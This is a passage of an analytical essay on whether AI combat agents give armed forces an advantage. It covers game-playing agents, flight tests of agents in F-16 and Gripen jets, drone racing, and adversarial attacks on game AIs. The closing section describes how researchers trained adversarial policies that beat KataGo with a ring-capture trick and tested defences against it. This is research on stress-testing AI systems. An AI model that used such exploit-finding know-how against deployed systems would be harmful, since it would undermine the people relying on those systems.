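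OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent with the 200-millisecond delay, has the best-documented record. Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one character, or hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the agent for ten months, mostly against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned. Without them, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 percent.

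The agent's advantages in information and coordination matter more. At each step, it received about 16,000 numbers covering everything its team could see. Human players could get nearly all the same information, but they had to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues doubted that this difference affected the comparison much, but Scharre counts seeing the whole map at once among the machine's main strengths. If he is right, part of the advantage depends on a complete and instant feed of data, which jamming or a broken radio link could interrupt.

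The five heroes also coordinated unusually well, timing their attacks precisely and wasting no damage. All five were controlled by copies of one network with nearly identical inputs, although Scharre describes them as controlled by different AI players. Each copy could in effect rely on the others to act as it would. A swarm of identical drones might have the same advantage, but a force that combines crewed aircraft, allied units and several makes of drone would not.

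A newer agent provides a cleaner test of decision-making. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online game in which two players raise armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. Both players are limited to one move every half-second, so the agent can't win by issuing orders faster than a person is allowed to, although people probably waste more of their turns. In two months on the public ranking ladder, it won 82.5 percent of 1,147 games. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

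These results support the idea that a machine can direct the same forces better than experts can, and that speed is only part of the reason. Still, the best human players won roughly a quarter and a third of their games. The game also leaves out much of what makes command difficult. Units carry out every order immediately. A public scoreboard shows the exact size of the enemy's army, even when the army itself is hidden. Victory means capturing one particular square, whereas governments at war often disagree internally about what would count as winning.

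### The weaknesses Scharre concedes

Scharre himself warns that the agents are brittle and that this could be fatal in combat, "where there are no rules". In one match, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes. The audience chose badly, and the agent kept using its usual tactics, which didn't suit those heroes. Libratus's opponents occasionally steered the game into situations it hadn't analysed properly. The strategy-game agents also relied heavily on winning small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. Scharre suspects that training often settles on whatever strategy is easiest to find.

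OpenAI Five also played a reduced version of Dota 2. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and it bought items using rules that programmers had written. Whenever the game changed, engineers had to adapt the network in a procedure they called surgery, which they performed more than twenty times in ten months. Scharre treats this as a sign of brittleness, which is partly fair, but many of the operations were needed because OpenAI had chosen to add features or enlarge the network. The procedure was also quick enough that the team could move the agent to a new version of the game only eight days before it beat the world champions.

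In a war, the enemy can change the conditions an agent was trained for at any time by introducing a new missile or a new kind of jamming. An air force that could notice the change, retrain its agent and install the new version in its aircraft within days would have a real advantage over one that needed months, even if both agents were equally brittle. Dealing with an enemy who deliberately searches for an agent's weaknesses is harder than making a routine software update.

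Scharre also mentions that agents trained only by self-play can be poor partners for people, because their training never required them to predict what a person will do. He adds that commanders may hesitate to follow a plan whose purpose they can't see. Researchers are working on this problem. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* tries to find ideas that only the machine has and teach them to people, with move 37 as its leading example.

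### How quickly people learn from machines

Go offers unusually good evidence on how long a tactic stays surprising, because professional games leave complete records. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. For each move, a strong program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. The difference, which averaged about 3.5 percentage points, measures how much a player loses by not choosing the program's move.

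After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, this gap hardly changed for a year and a half. Players could study AlphaGo's moves but not the reasoning behind them. In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, a free program of the same kind, and similar programs and teaching tools soon followed. Players could now try out any position, see how the program rated each option and see how it would respond to a different move. The gap narrowed markedly, but only in the first 50 moves of the game. Professionals who had no access to the programs because they were doing military service did not improve, which makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

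The players learned more than the machine's specific moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, extended the analysis to 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. Human play had improved little for 66 years and then improved sharply. Players got better even when they chose a different move from the machine's, and when they replied to an opponent's move that the machine would not have recommended. They also began trying new moves earlier in the game. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, likewise found the largest gains early in the game, where uncertainty is greatest. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises the findings on Go, the improvement Choi's team measured levelled off at about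 two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

Human Go players have come closer to the best programs in style than in strength. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures complexity by how strongly the groups of stones on a board depend on one another. By this measure, the best programs' games are now about as complex as those of modern professionals, or only slightly more so. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Taken literally, a difference of 1,285 points means that the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

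So people can adopt a machine's ideas within a couple of years, but they can't reproduce the calculation behind them. Poker players have done much the same. Overbets have become far more common in high-stakes games since 2017, and professionals now routinely train with poker programs. By analogy, fighter pilots could learn to expect the head-on shot, to turn away earlier and perhaps to take that shot themselves in war, but they couldn't learn to hold their aim as steadily as Heron's agent.

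The long delay before Leela Zero suggests that secrecy would help the side that had a learned tactic first. Go players had the complete record of AlphaGo's games and still learned little from it. The professionals facing Libratus received a list of every hand it had held after each day's play, but still lost. An enemy pilot who survives an encounter with an unfamiliar tactic would have much less information. But an enemy who captured the software, or built something similar, could study the tactic for as long as they needed.

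### Rivals with agents of their own

An enemy air force can train its own agents to keep up, rather than rely on its pilots. Scharre himself said in his 2024 talk that the spread of algorithms is hard to control, because researchers publish their breakthroughs online, and that any advantage is more likely to come from data or computing hardware.

Air combat research already shows this openness. Chinese military writers describe war that runs largely on AI with a term usually translated as "intelligentized" warfare, and Chinese researchers publish on the subject in English. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a free training environment for combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and long-range missiles. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. Most of the simulated aircraft are American, including the F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22, and they fly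 on JSBSim, the same open-source flight model that DARPA's contest used. The software runs a one-on-one fight about 104 times faster than real time on a single desktop computer.

Sun and Tan also trained a policy on the F-16 alone and then used it to fly four other types of aircraft. The policy chooses the heading, altitude and speed and when to fire, while a separate controller moves the control surfaces. With controllers adapted to each type, the policy reached an average win rate of 45.5 percent without retraining. Anyone, including American researchers, can download the code for an environment to train such agents, though these results don't show what China's air force can do in the air.

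A shortage of computing power may not hold rivals back much either. Scharre recommends strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which make sense for large language models because they need huge data centres. Agents that learn to fight can be much smaller. Heron was a small contractor and trained its winning agent in about five weeks. OpenAI used up to 1,536 graphics processors to train its Dota agent in 2018 and 2019, whereas Straka and colleagues needed only four for a week, and their finished agent ran on a laptop. Their game is much simpler, so comparing the two figures doesn't directly measure progress. But a country wouldn't need thousands of the latest chips to train a capable dogfighting agent.

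Data and access are probably the better barriers. Scharre (2026) puts Chinese language models only a few months behind the leading American ones, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the American models' answers, a practice known as distillation. Those companies can question a commercial chatbot millions of times, which they can't do with the software in a fighter aircraft. An air force also has unpublished flight recordings, radar measurements and details of its missiles, and a simulator built on them would be better than one built from open sources. A lead in combat agents could therefore last longer than a lead in chatbots, although nobody has published a measurement of either side's best agents.

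The earlier calculation about head-on attacks changes once a rival catches up. Against an opponent who never hits, with a 10 percent chance of collision, the shot was worth taking even for an aircraft worth almost ten of the enemy's. Two equally good agents are equally likely to win the exchange, so the shot is worth taking only for the side with the cheaper aircraft, whatever the risk of collision. This is true even though both agents still aim better than any human pilot.

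### From winning fights to winning wars

An air force that wins most of its dogfights still may not win its wars. Scharre himself stresses this in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), where he describes the American campaign against Iran, which lasted 39 days from 28 February. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes and dominated the air, but Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. When Scharre wrote in June, Iran's government still controlled the Strait of Hormuz and the United States had not achieved its objectives.

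Better dogfighting would have made little difference in that war. The American side struggled to protect bases, replace interceptors and turn military damage into a political result. Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft at a base in the Gulf and struck five refuelling tankers. American forces sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone. The war shows that even overwhelming tactical superiority may achieve little, though one war can't prove that such superiority is never useful.

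Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the gap between the two sides' military technology averaged less than three years. If opponents usually have similar equipment, something else must explain most victories. Biddle's answer is force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, such as whether it disperses them, keeps them under cover and coordinates different arms. His evidence weakens the case for a decisive technological lead but doesn't settle it, because it comes from land warfare before drones were common, and air combat has often rewarded better equipment more directly.

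Countries have also gained little from some technologies they invented. Americans invented the aeroplane, but by the Second World War this gave the United States "no meaningful advantage", Scharre said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*. Britain was the first to develop aircraft carriers and had some of the best aircraft technology, yet it fell behind Japan and the United States in using them, partly because it had put the air force rather than the navy in charge of naval aviation.

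The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences by how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Learned tactics seem cheap to develop but hard to adopt. A squadron that flies with combat agents needs new training, new rules about who may authorise an attack and people who can retrain the software. Some officers will also lose work they value. The US Navy turned a planned combat drone for its carriers into a refuelling aircraft, in Scharre's view to protect pilots' jobs. If Horowitz's account is right, the software will spread faster than the ability to use it, and any advantage will go to the forces that reorganise best.

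Some scholars doubt that machines can take over so much of the work of war. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that when technologically equal opponents fight for survival, each keeps escalating in response to the other, and only large numbers of people can resolve the struggle. This is an argument against replacing soldiers with machines, and Scharre's case doesn't depend on replacing them. But it does suggest that once the agents on both sides cancel each other out, the outcome might again depend on the number of troops, industrial production and the willingness to go on fighting.

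### A better force or a lasting lead

The strongest claims for AI in war are about adopting it first. An article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, quotes a prediction that the first states to integrate AI and drones will have a "prodigious military advantage". This prediction does not distinguish an absolute gain, where a force fights better than it did before, from a lasting lead, where it fights better than its rival and still does after the rival has had time to respond.

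The games and the dogfights are good evidence of an absolute gain, at least under the conditions of each test. They are weak evidence of a lasting lead, because nearly all of them matched a machine against people, and both sides would have machines in a war between advanced militaries. Later developments in Go, poker and published air combat research are evidence against a long lead. Scharre's essays are consistent with this. In 2023 he expected "tremendous advantages" for the armed forces that learned best how to use AI, but he did not claim that inventing it would be enough. In 2026 he wrote that the United States has no discernible advantage in drones or AI and won't be able to gain one. The most he hopes for is a small lead in "a constant race", perhaps extended from three months to 18.

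A short lead can still be worth having. *Future of Warfare* (Scharre, 2015), testimony to the US Senate, describes military competition as a cycle of innovations and countermeasures in which a slightly longer-range missile, or a longer spear, can decide who lives. The campaign against Iran lasted 39 days, less than the three-month lead Scharre now attributes to American AI companies. But a lead in the laboratory helps only if the technology reaches aircraft before rivals catch up. Scharre thinks AI currently spreads faster than the US military can adopt it. If so, a rival may have the same technology before American squadrons have learned to use it.

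An air force without combat agents could be badly outmatched by one that has them. Each side therefore has a reason to adopt them even if neither expects to stay ahead, and the same competition pressures both to leave more decisions to the agents.

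## From simulation to real aircraft

Policies often perform worse, or behave differently, when engineers move them from a simulator to a real machine. This simulation-to-reality gap matters because the case for a military advantage and the pressure to adopt combat agents both rest on the assumption that an agent that wins in simulation can also win in the air.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the difference between the two worlds from the difference in a policy's results. They measure the latter as

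performance gap = |J_sim − J_real|

where J_sim and J_real are the average total rewards that the same policy earns in the simulator and in reality. The two worlds always differ, because every simulator simplifies. The performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences.

A simulated fighter differs from a real one first in its flight model. Engineers never know the exact mass, drag and engine response of a particular jet, its parts wear out, and turbulence is too chaotic to reproduce. Sensors differ too. Many simulators add the same simple random error to every measurement, whereas real errors tend to persist and depend on what the aircraft is doing. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that infrared cameras can lose a target against a low-contrast sky, and radar can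 leave the target's range or speed ambiguous.

Delay also matters, because real control surfaces take time to move. A target crossing at 600 feet per second travels 60 feet in a tenth of a second. At a range of 3,000 feet, that carries it from the centre of the AlphaDogfight cone to outside it, unless the agent has learned to allow for the delay. Simulators may also lack a real system's protective software. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that engineers often install it only on the real robot, so the policy has had no practice with being overridden.

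The main remedy is domain randomisation, which can also expose simulator artefacts. Engineers vary the simulator's physics, delays and sensor noise from one practice fight to the next. A policy that relies on one exact value will lose many of these fights, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. Engineers hope the real aircraft falls within that range. Randomisation doesn't correct errors in parts of the simulator that engineers didn't think to vary.

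Making an agent more robust can reduce its performance. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained several policies for the same racing drone. They varied the drone's physical properties by 15 to 50 percent for the fastest policy, which flew the course in about 16 seconds, and by 40 to 55 percent for the most reliable, which took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88 percent of 43 real flights. The two policies also had different reward functions, so the amount of variation may explain only part of the difference. An agent robust enough to fly a real jet may not be as good as the one that set the record in the simulator.

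### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In early December 2022, DARPA's contractors loaded their agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The agents controlled the jet for more than 17 hours in total, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). The agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021.

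In these first flights, the agents flew a real aircraft against simulated adversaries, using simulated weapons, while a safety pilot on board stood ready to take control. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulation results. The full release, which SpaceWar reprinted, does not describe these differences.

The X-62A first fought a crewed F-16 in September 2023, but the Air Force did not announce this until April 2024. The 412th Test Wing, the Air Force unit at Edwards that announced it, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements. Pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

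The agent did not have to find its opponent, because pods on both jets sent the F-16's position and movement to the X-62A by data link, Hefron told The War Zone and other reporters. He said these data still contained noise, unlike the exact numbers in a simulator. An enemy would not broadcast its position, but Colonel James Valpiani, who then headed the Air Force Test Pilot School, defended the arrangement as a way to isolate one variable at a time. Because the agent was given the opponent's position, a failure to see the opponent could not explain any change in its flying. Valpiani said they still found many deviations from the simulation.

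In the nose-to-nose engagements, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. But Heron's winning attack in 2020 depended on getting closer. Under the AlphaDogfight damage formula, only 16 percent of the damage in a full head-on pass occurs between 3,000 and 2,000 feet. It is unclear from published accounts whether the agent took simulated gunshots during these passes. The flights therefore show that an agent can safely fly a real jet towards another, but they did not test the forward-quarter gunshot as Heron's agent used it.

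They also don't show who won. Valpiani told reporters in April 2024 that he could not discuss the result, for "national security reasons". The Air Force's account gives no score, and neither does Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by one of the company's lead engineers. The case study does give the benchmarks for deciding whether an agent was ready to fly, which were a kill rate of more than 90 percent in offensive matches and a death rate of less than 10 percent in defensive ones, but these are not results against the human pilot. The secrecy doesn't indicate who won, because the Air Force would have reasons to hide a strong result from rivals as well as a weak one.

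### What happened to the aggressive tactics

During early test flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, which made the engagements difficult to fly. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety, though it gives no figures.

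Shield AI doesn't publish the rule, but an invented example shows how one could work. Suppose an attacker may close no more than a tenth of the remaining distance each second. It can close at up to 300 feet per second at 3,000 feet, but only 100 at 1,000 feet, so it is always at least ten seconds from a collision. If it kept closing at 300 feet per second, it would be only 3.3 seconds away at 1,000 feet. The slower approach also gives the attacker more time to steady its aim, because getting from 3,000 feet to 1,000 takes about 11 seconds instead of less than seven.

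This would explain how one rule could improve both safety and precision, and it suggests that part of the agent's aggression was a mistake rather than a daring tactic that people were too cautious to use. But Shield AI doesn't say whether the troublesome approaches came from ahead or behind, so the episode isn't direct evidence about head-on attacks.

The test rules at Edwards also removed some of the advantage that head-on attacks had in the contest. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, and breaking either limit was grounds for stopping the fight. Heron's agent never faced these limits. By the contest's formula, 36 percent of the damage in a full head-on pass comes at distances between 500 and 1,000 feet.

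### Evading simulated missiles

Two years later an agent flew a manoeuvre that pilots did not recognise. In the HAVE REMY project, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division and students at the Test Pilot School trained agents to evade surface-to-air missiles and flew them on the X-62A about half a dozen times in autumn 2025. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved on to more realistic simulators, where students sat in the cockpit and watched them fly, and at least five reached the aircraft.

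After a normal take-off, the jet's crew used a tablet to choose a scenario and an agent, then pressed "go". Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the onboard AI detected a missile, but both the missile and the warning were simulated. The crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, the missile had hit, or the aircraft had exceeded its safety limits.

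Most of the time the agents did what pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled an agent turning left in a way a pilot would not. A pilot would bank left and pull back on the stick, which presses the crew into their seats. The agent banked right and pushed the stick forward, so the aircraft curved left while the crew floated out of their seats, and then it dived. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes evaded missiles in ways he did not recognise as traditional.

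This is better evidence than AlphaDogfight that an unfamiliar learned manoeuvre can transfer to a real fighter. People tolerate negative g badly, so pilots have a reason to avoid this turn that would not apply to an uncrewed aircraft. But although the jet flew the turn, the turn's effect on the missile depended on a computer model of how the missile steers. If that model is wrong, the manoeuvre could be a simulator artefact even though a real aircraft can fly it.

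The participants wanted to know whether the agents would fly in the air as they had in the simulator, and they concluded that they did. They were not trying to count how many missiles the agents dodged, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports "robust sim-to-real transfer" in over 100 test points (individual planned trials within a flight), but gives no measure of the remaining gap between simulation and real flight. The company's engineers could also recreate behaviour from a flight in simulation, correct the agent and send an update to the aircraft within hours.

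### Flying on live sensor data

In the HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026, the X-62A had to track a real aircraft with its own sensor, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. An agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38, a small jet trainer, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that a human safety pilot was aboard.

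In the earlier dogfights, the opponent helped the agent locate it, which was one of the agent's largest advantages. HAVE HEAT removed that help. Its infrared sensor is also useful militarily because it emits nothing that would warn a target and radio jamming does not affect it, as TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* explains. An enemy would therefore be less able to blind the agent by cutting a radio link.

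An intercept is much simpler than a dogfight, however. The agent had to fly into a suitable position relative to the T-38, and neither Lockheed Martin nor DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes the trainer as turning to evade it or fighting back. The success rate is also unknown, because the 27 successful intercepts were reported without the number of attempts. The agent probably did not work from raw infrared images, since Lockheed Martin describes the pod as tracking the jet and feeding data to the agent. If so, the pod mainly handled the hard problem of picking a target out of the sky.

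Engineers have tested automatic safety limits on the same aircraft, in a project alongside HAVE HEAT and in the 2024 flights that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes.

The next step was to move from one specially built aircraft to ordinary fighters. Under a programme called VENOM, the Air Force is fitting six F-16s with a kit that lets an agent fly them without changes to their core software. According to the U.S. Air Force, these aircraft began flying in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in July. The pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. The flight tested basic control of the aircraft, not combat. DARPA (2026) says the pilot can change between human and AI control by flipping a switch.

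The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, or AIR, which aims to develop agents that can fight in groups beyond visual range. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July, described the plan to Aerospace America. The agents will start with dogfighting, then fight single opponents at growing distances, and later fly two-against-two and four-against-four battles. Human pilots may need one or two years to become proficient in four-against-four combat. The agents will use the sensors and communications of ordinary F-16s, but the missiles will still be simulated. Electronic warfare will come later, and the finished agents are meant for the Air Force's planned combat drones.

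Valpiani called this a "sea change" because all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI combat had used simulation in place of what a pilot experiences. That is only partly right, since HAVE HEAT had already used live infrared data in April, though the Air Force and Lockheed Martin did not announce it until August. AIR is still a much harder test, because the agents will have to deal with what Valpiani called "uncertainty, deception and degradation" while an opponent tries to beat them.

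### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing provides a public score against expert humans in the real world, which the fighter tests lack. Pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on a real indoor track. Swift won 15 of 25 races, beating one champion 5–4, another 4–3 and the third 6–3. It also recorded the fastest race, by half a second.

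In real flight, Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, which helped at the start. It also gained time in sharp turns by following a tighter path than the champions. In one manoeuvre, a diving half-loop through two gates, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people plan only about one gate ahead, while Swift learned in training to give up some time early in a turn to save more later. Human pilots also turned to face the next gate sooner, perhaps because they were used to keeping it in view.

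Swift's engineers trained its policy in simulation, but they also needed real data. They flew the real drone around the track and recorded where its sensor readings and motion differed from the simulator's predictions. They then added models of those errors to the simulator and continued the training there. This worked because Swift raced on one known track, with the drone that had supplied the data. An air force could collect the same kind of data on its own aircraft, but it would have far less on an enemy's.

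Only two of Swift's ten defeats came from flying too slowly; four came from colliding with its opponent and four from hitting a gate. Swift had no information about the other drone, so it aimed for the same fast time whether it was ahead or behind. The champions could slow down to protect a lead. They could also often keep flying after a crash, which Swift had never learned to do.

In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. The organisers allowed it one camera, but no outside positioning system or precise measurements of the track. Bahnam and colleagues report that it beat three world champions in succession and finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds. Its margin over them is hard to judge, because the published results give no time for any of the three in the heat they lost, and none for the autonomous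 drone in the final. But the defeated semi-finalist took 19.71 seconds in another heat, so the autonomous drone was probably faster.

The Delft team's simulations predicted finishing times well but crash rates poorly, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's vision. The same could happen with combat agents, since a simulator can predict how well an agent performs when all goes to plan and still be a poor guide to how often it fails. The drone also came third in a race against three other AI drones, because it had no way to avoid collisions.

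A human pilot won the rematch between people and machines at the next championship, in January 2026. Minchan Kim of South Korea and the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing's drone had won four races each, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. In the ninth race, the drone hit a gate and could not recover. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes Kim as waiting for the machine to make a mistake. The results since 2023 suggest that the best machines are about as likely to win as the best people, and that the machines lose mainly because they crash, not because they are too slow.

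### Centaur on the Gripen E

European companies, like American programmes, have put an agent in control of a fighter. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that its Gripen E had made three flights between 28 May and 3 June under the control of Centaur, an agent from the German defence company Helsing. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in practice combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot on board to fire. The pilot could take over from Centaur. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

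Centaur's task was closer than a dogfight to how fighter pilots now expect to fight, and Saab's jet was a current combat aircraft rather than a testbed. At long range, though, precise aim matters less than deciding when to approach, shoot or turn away. A successful flight shows that an agent can make these decisions in time and that the aircraft can carry them out. To show that the decisions were better than a pilot's, Saab would have to publish results from many engagements with realistically modelled weapons.

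### Which kinds of superiority have been shown

The strongest evidence from outside simulation concerns how well agents execute manoeuvres. Swift and its successors flew real drones faster than human champions, partly by taking paths that people did not use. They did this on fixed courses, where a crash could destroy a drone but would not kill a pilot. Fighter agents have shown they can control a jet through hard manoeuvres, but without a score, nobody outside the programmes can tell whether they did so better than the pilots they fought.

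There is less evidence that agents choose better tactics in real combat. HAVE REMY showed that a real F-16 can fly an unfamiliar evasive turn, but not that the turn defeats a real missile. The advantage of perfect information has not carried over. In the 2023 dogfights the opponent supplied its own position, and the agent in HAVE HEAT had a real sensor but, as far as the published accounts show, no opponent trying to escape. A willingness to take risks helped Heron's agent win in 2020, but Shield AI's engineers trained some of it out once pilots had to share airspace with the agent.

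These results don't rule out a large advantage. Engineers designed most of the flights to test one part of the system at a time, and the Air Force may know more than it has published. But nobody has publicly shown an agent beating a human pilot in real fighters when the agent has to find its opponent with its own sensors. AIR's planned one-against-one fights could show whether an agent can do this, if DARPA publishes the score.

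## Opponents who look for the weakness

The score of a dogfight or a race measures an agent's average strength, which is how often it wins against the opponents it happens to meet. An enemy at war will look for the way of fighting that the agent handles worst. The agent's performance against it is its worst-case strength, which can be terrible even when its average strength is superhuman.

### Why a champion can lose to a specialist

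The table gives invented win rates for two agents, Champion and Steady. Engineers trained and tested both against the opponents in the first two columns. An enemy later built the specialist in the last column solely to beat Champion.

| Agent | Against rule-based opponents | Against other trained agents | Against the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Steady | 75% | 70% | 55% |

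If the engineers split their tests equally between the first two kinds of opponent, Champion wins 92.5 percent of fights and Steady wins 72.5 percent, so they will choose Champion. Champion remains the better choice as long as the specialist turns up in fewer than two fights out of seven, but an enemy who has the specialist can send it to every fight.

The specialist doesn't have to be good at anything else. As in rock-paper-scissors, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Reinforcement learning corrects a mistake only if it lowers the agent's reward in training. If no training opponent ever steers the fight into the situation where Champion makes the mistake, training won't correct it.

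Exploitability puts a number on this weakness:

exploitability = best win rate any opponent can reach against the agent − win rate that opponent could reach against perfect play

With equal aircraft, a neutral start and draws counted as half a win, the second term is 50 percent. Champion's exploitability is therefore at least 45 percentage points, and more if some opponent outside the table does better than the specialist. An agent with an exploitability of zero plays a Nash equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can do better against it than against perfect play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this measure averaged over both players, and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents.

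In small games, a computer can work out the best possible opponent exactly. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for this method, so researchers train an opponent, called an adversarial policy, against a frozen copy of the agent. The opponent's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. If training finds no weakness, the agent may be sound, or the search may have been too weak.

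### Losing to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested opponents trained to exploit weaknesses in simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 percent without standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, which made the runner move badly. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of games.

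A blocker that lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, so strangeness alone did not produce this effect. The adversary had found the particular positions that disrupted this runner, using less than 3 percent as many training steps as the runner had.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots moved less well than people, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The researchers could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but they did not use its internal weights.

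Their adversary played against frozen versions of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It then faced the strongest version, which was set to search more and more positions before each move.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and it won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search. The team blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The second adversary exploited a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe and usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

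When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million positions, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary was still a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows it losing by 65.5 and 36.5 points to Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go.

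Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He also beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other leading programs. The adversary itself did much less well against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. It kept playing as if its opponent would reply like KataGo, whereas Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it.

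### Blocking one attack and missing the next

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary more training, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

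Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. In one, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They trained new attacks against each defence.

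| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
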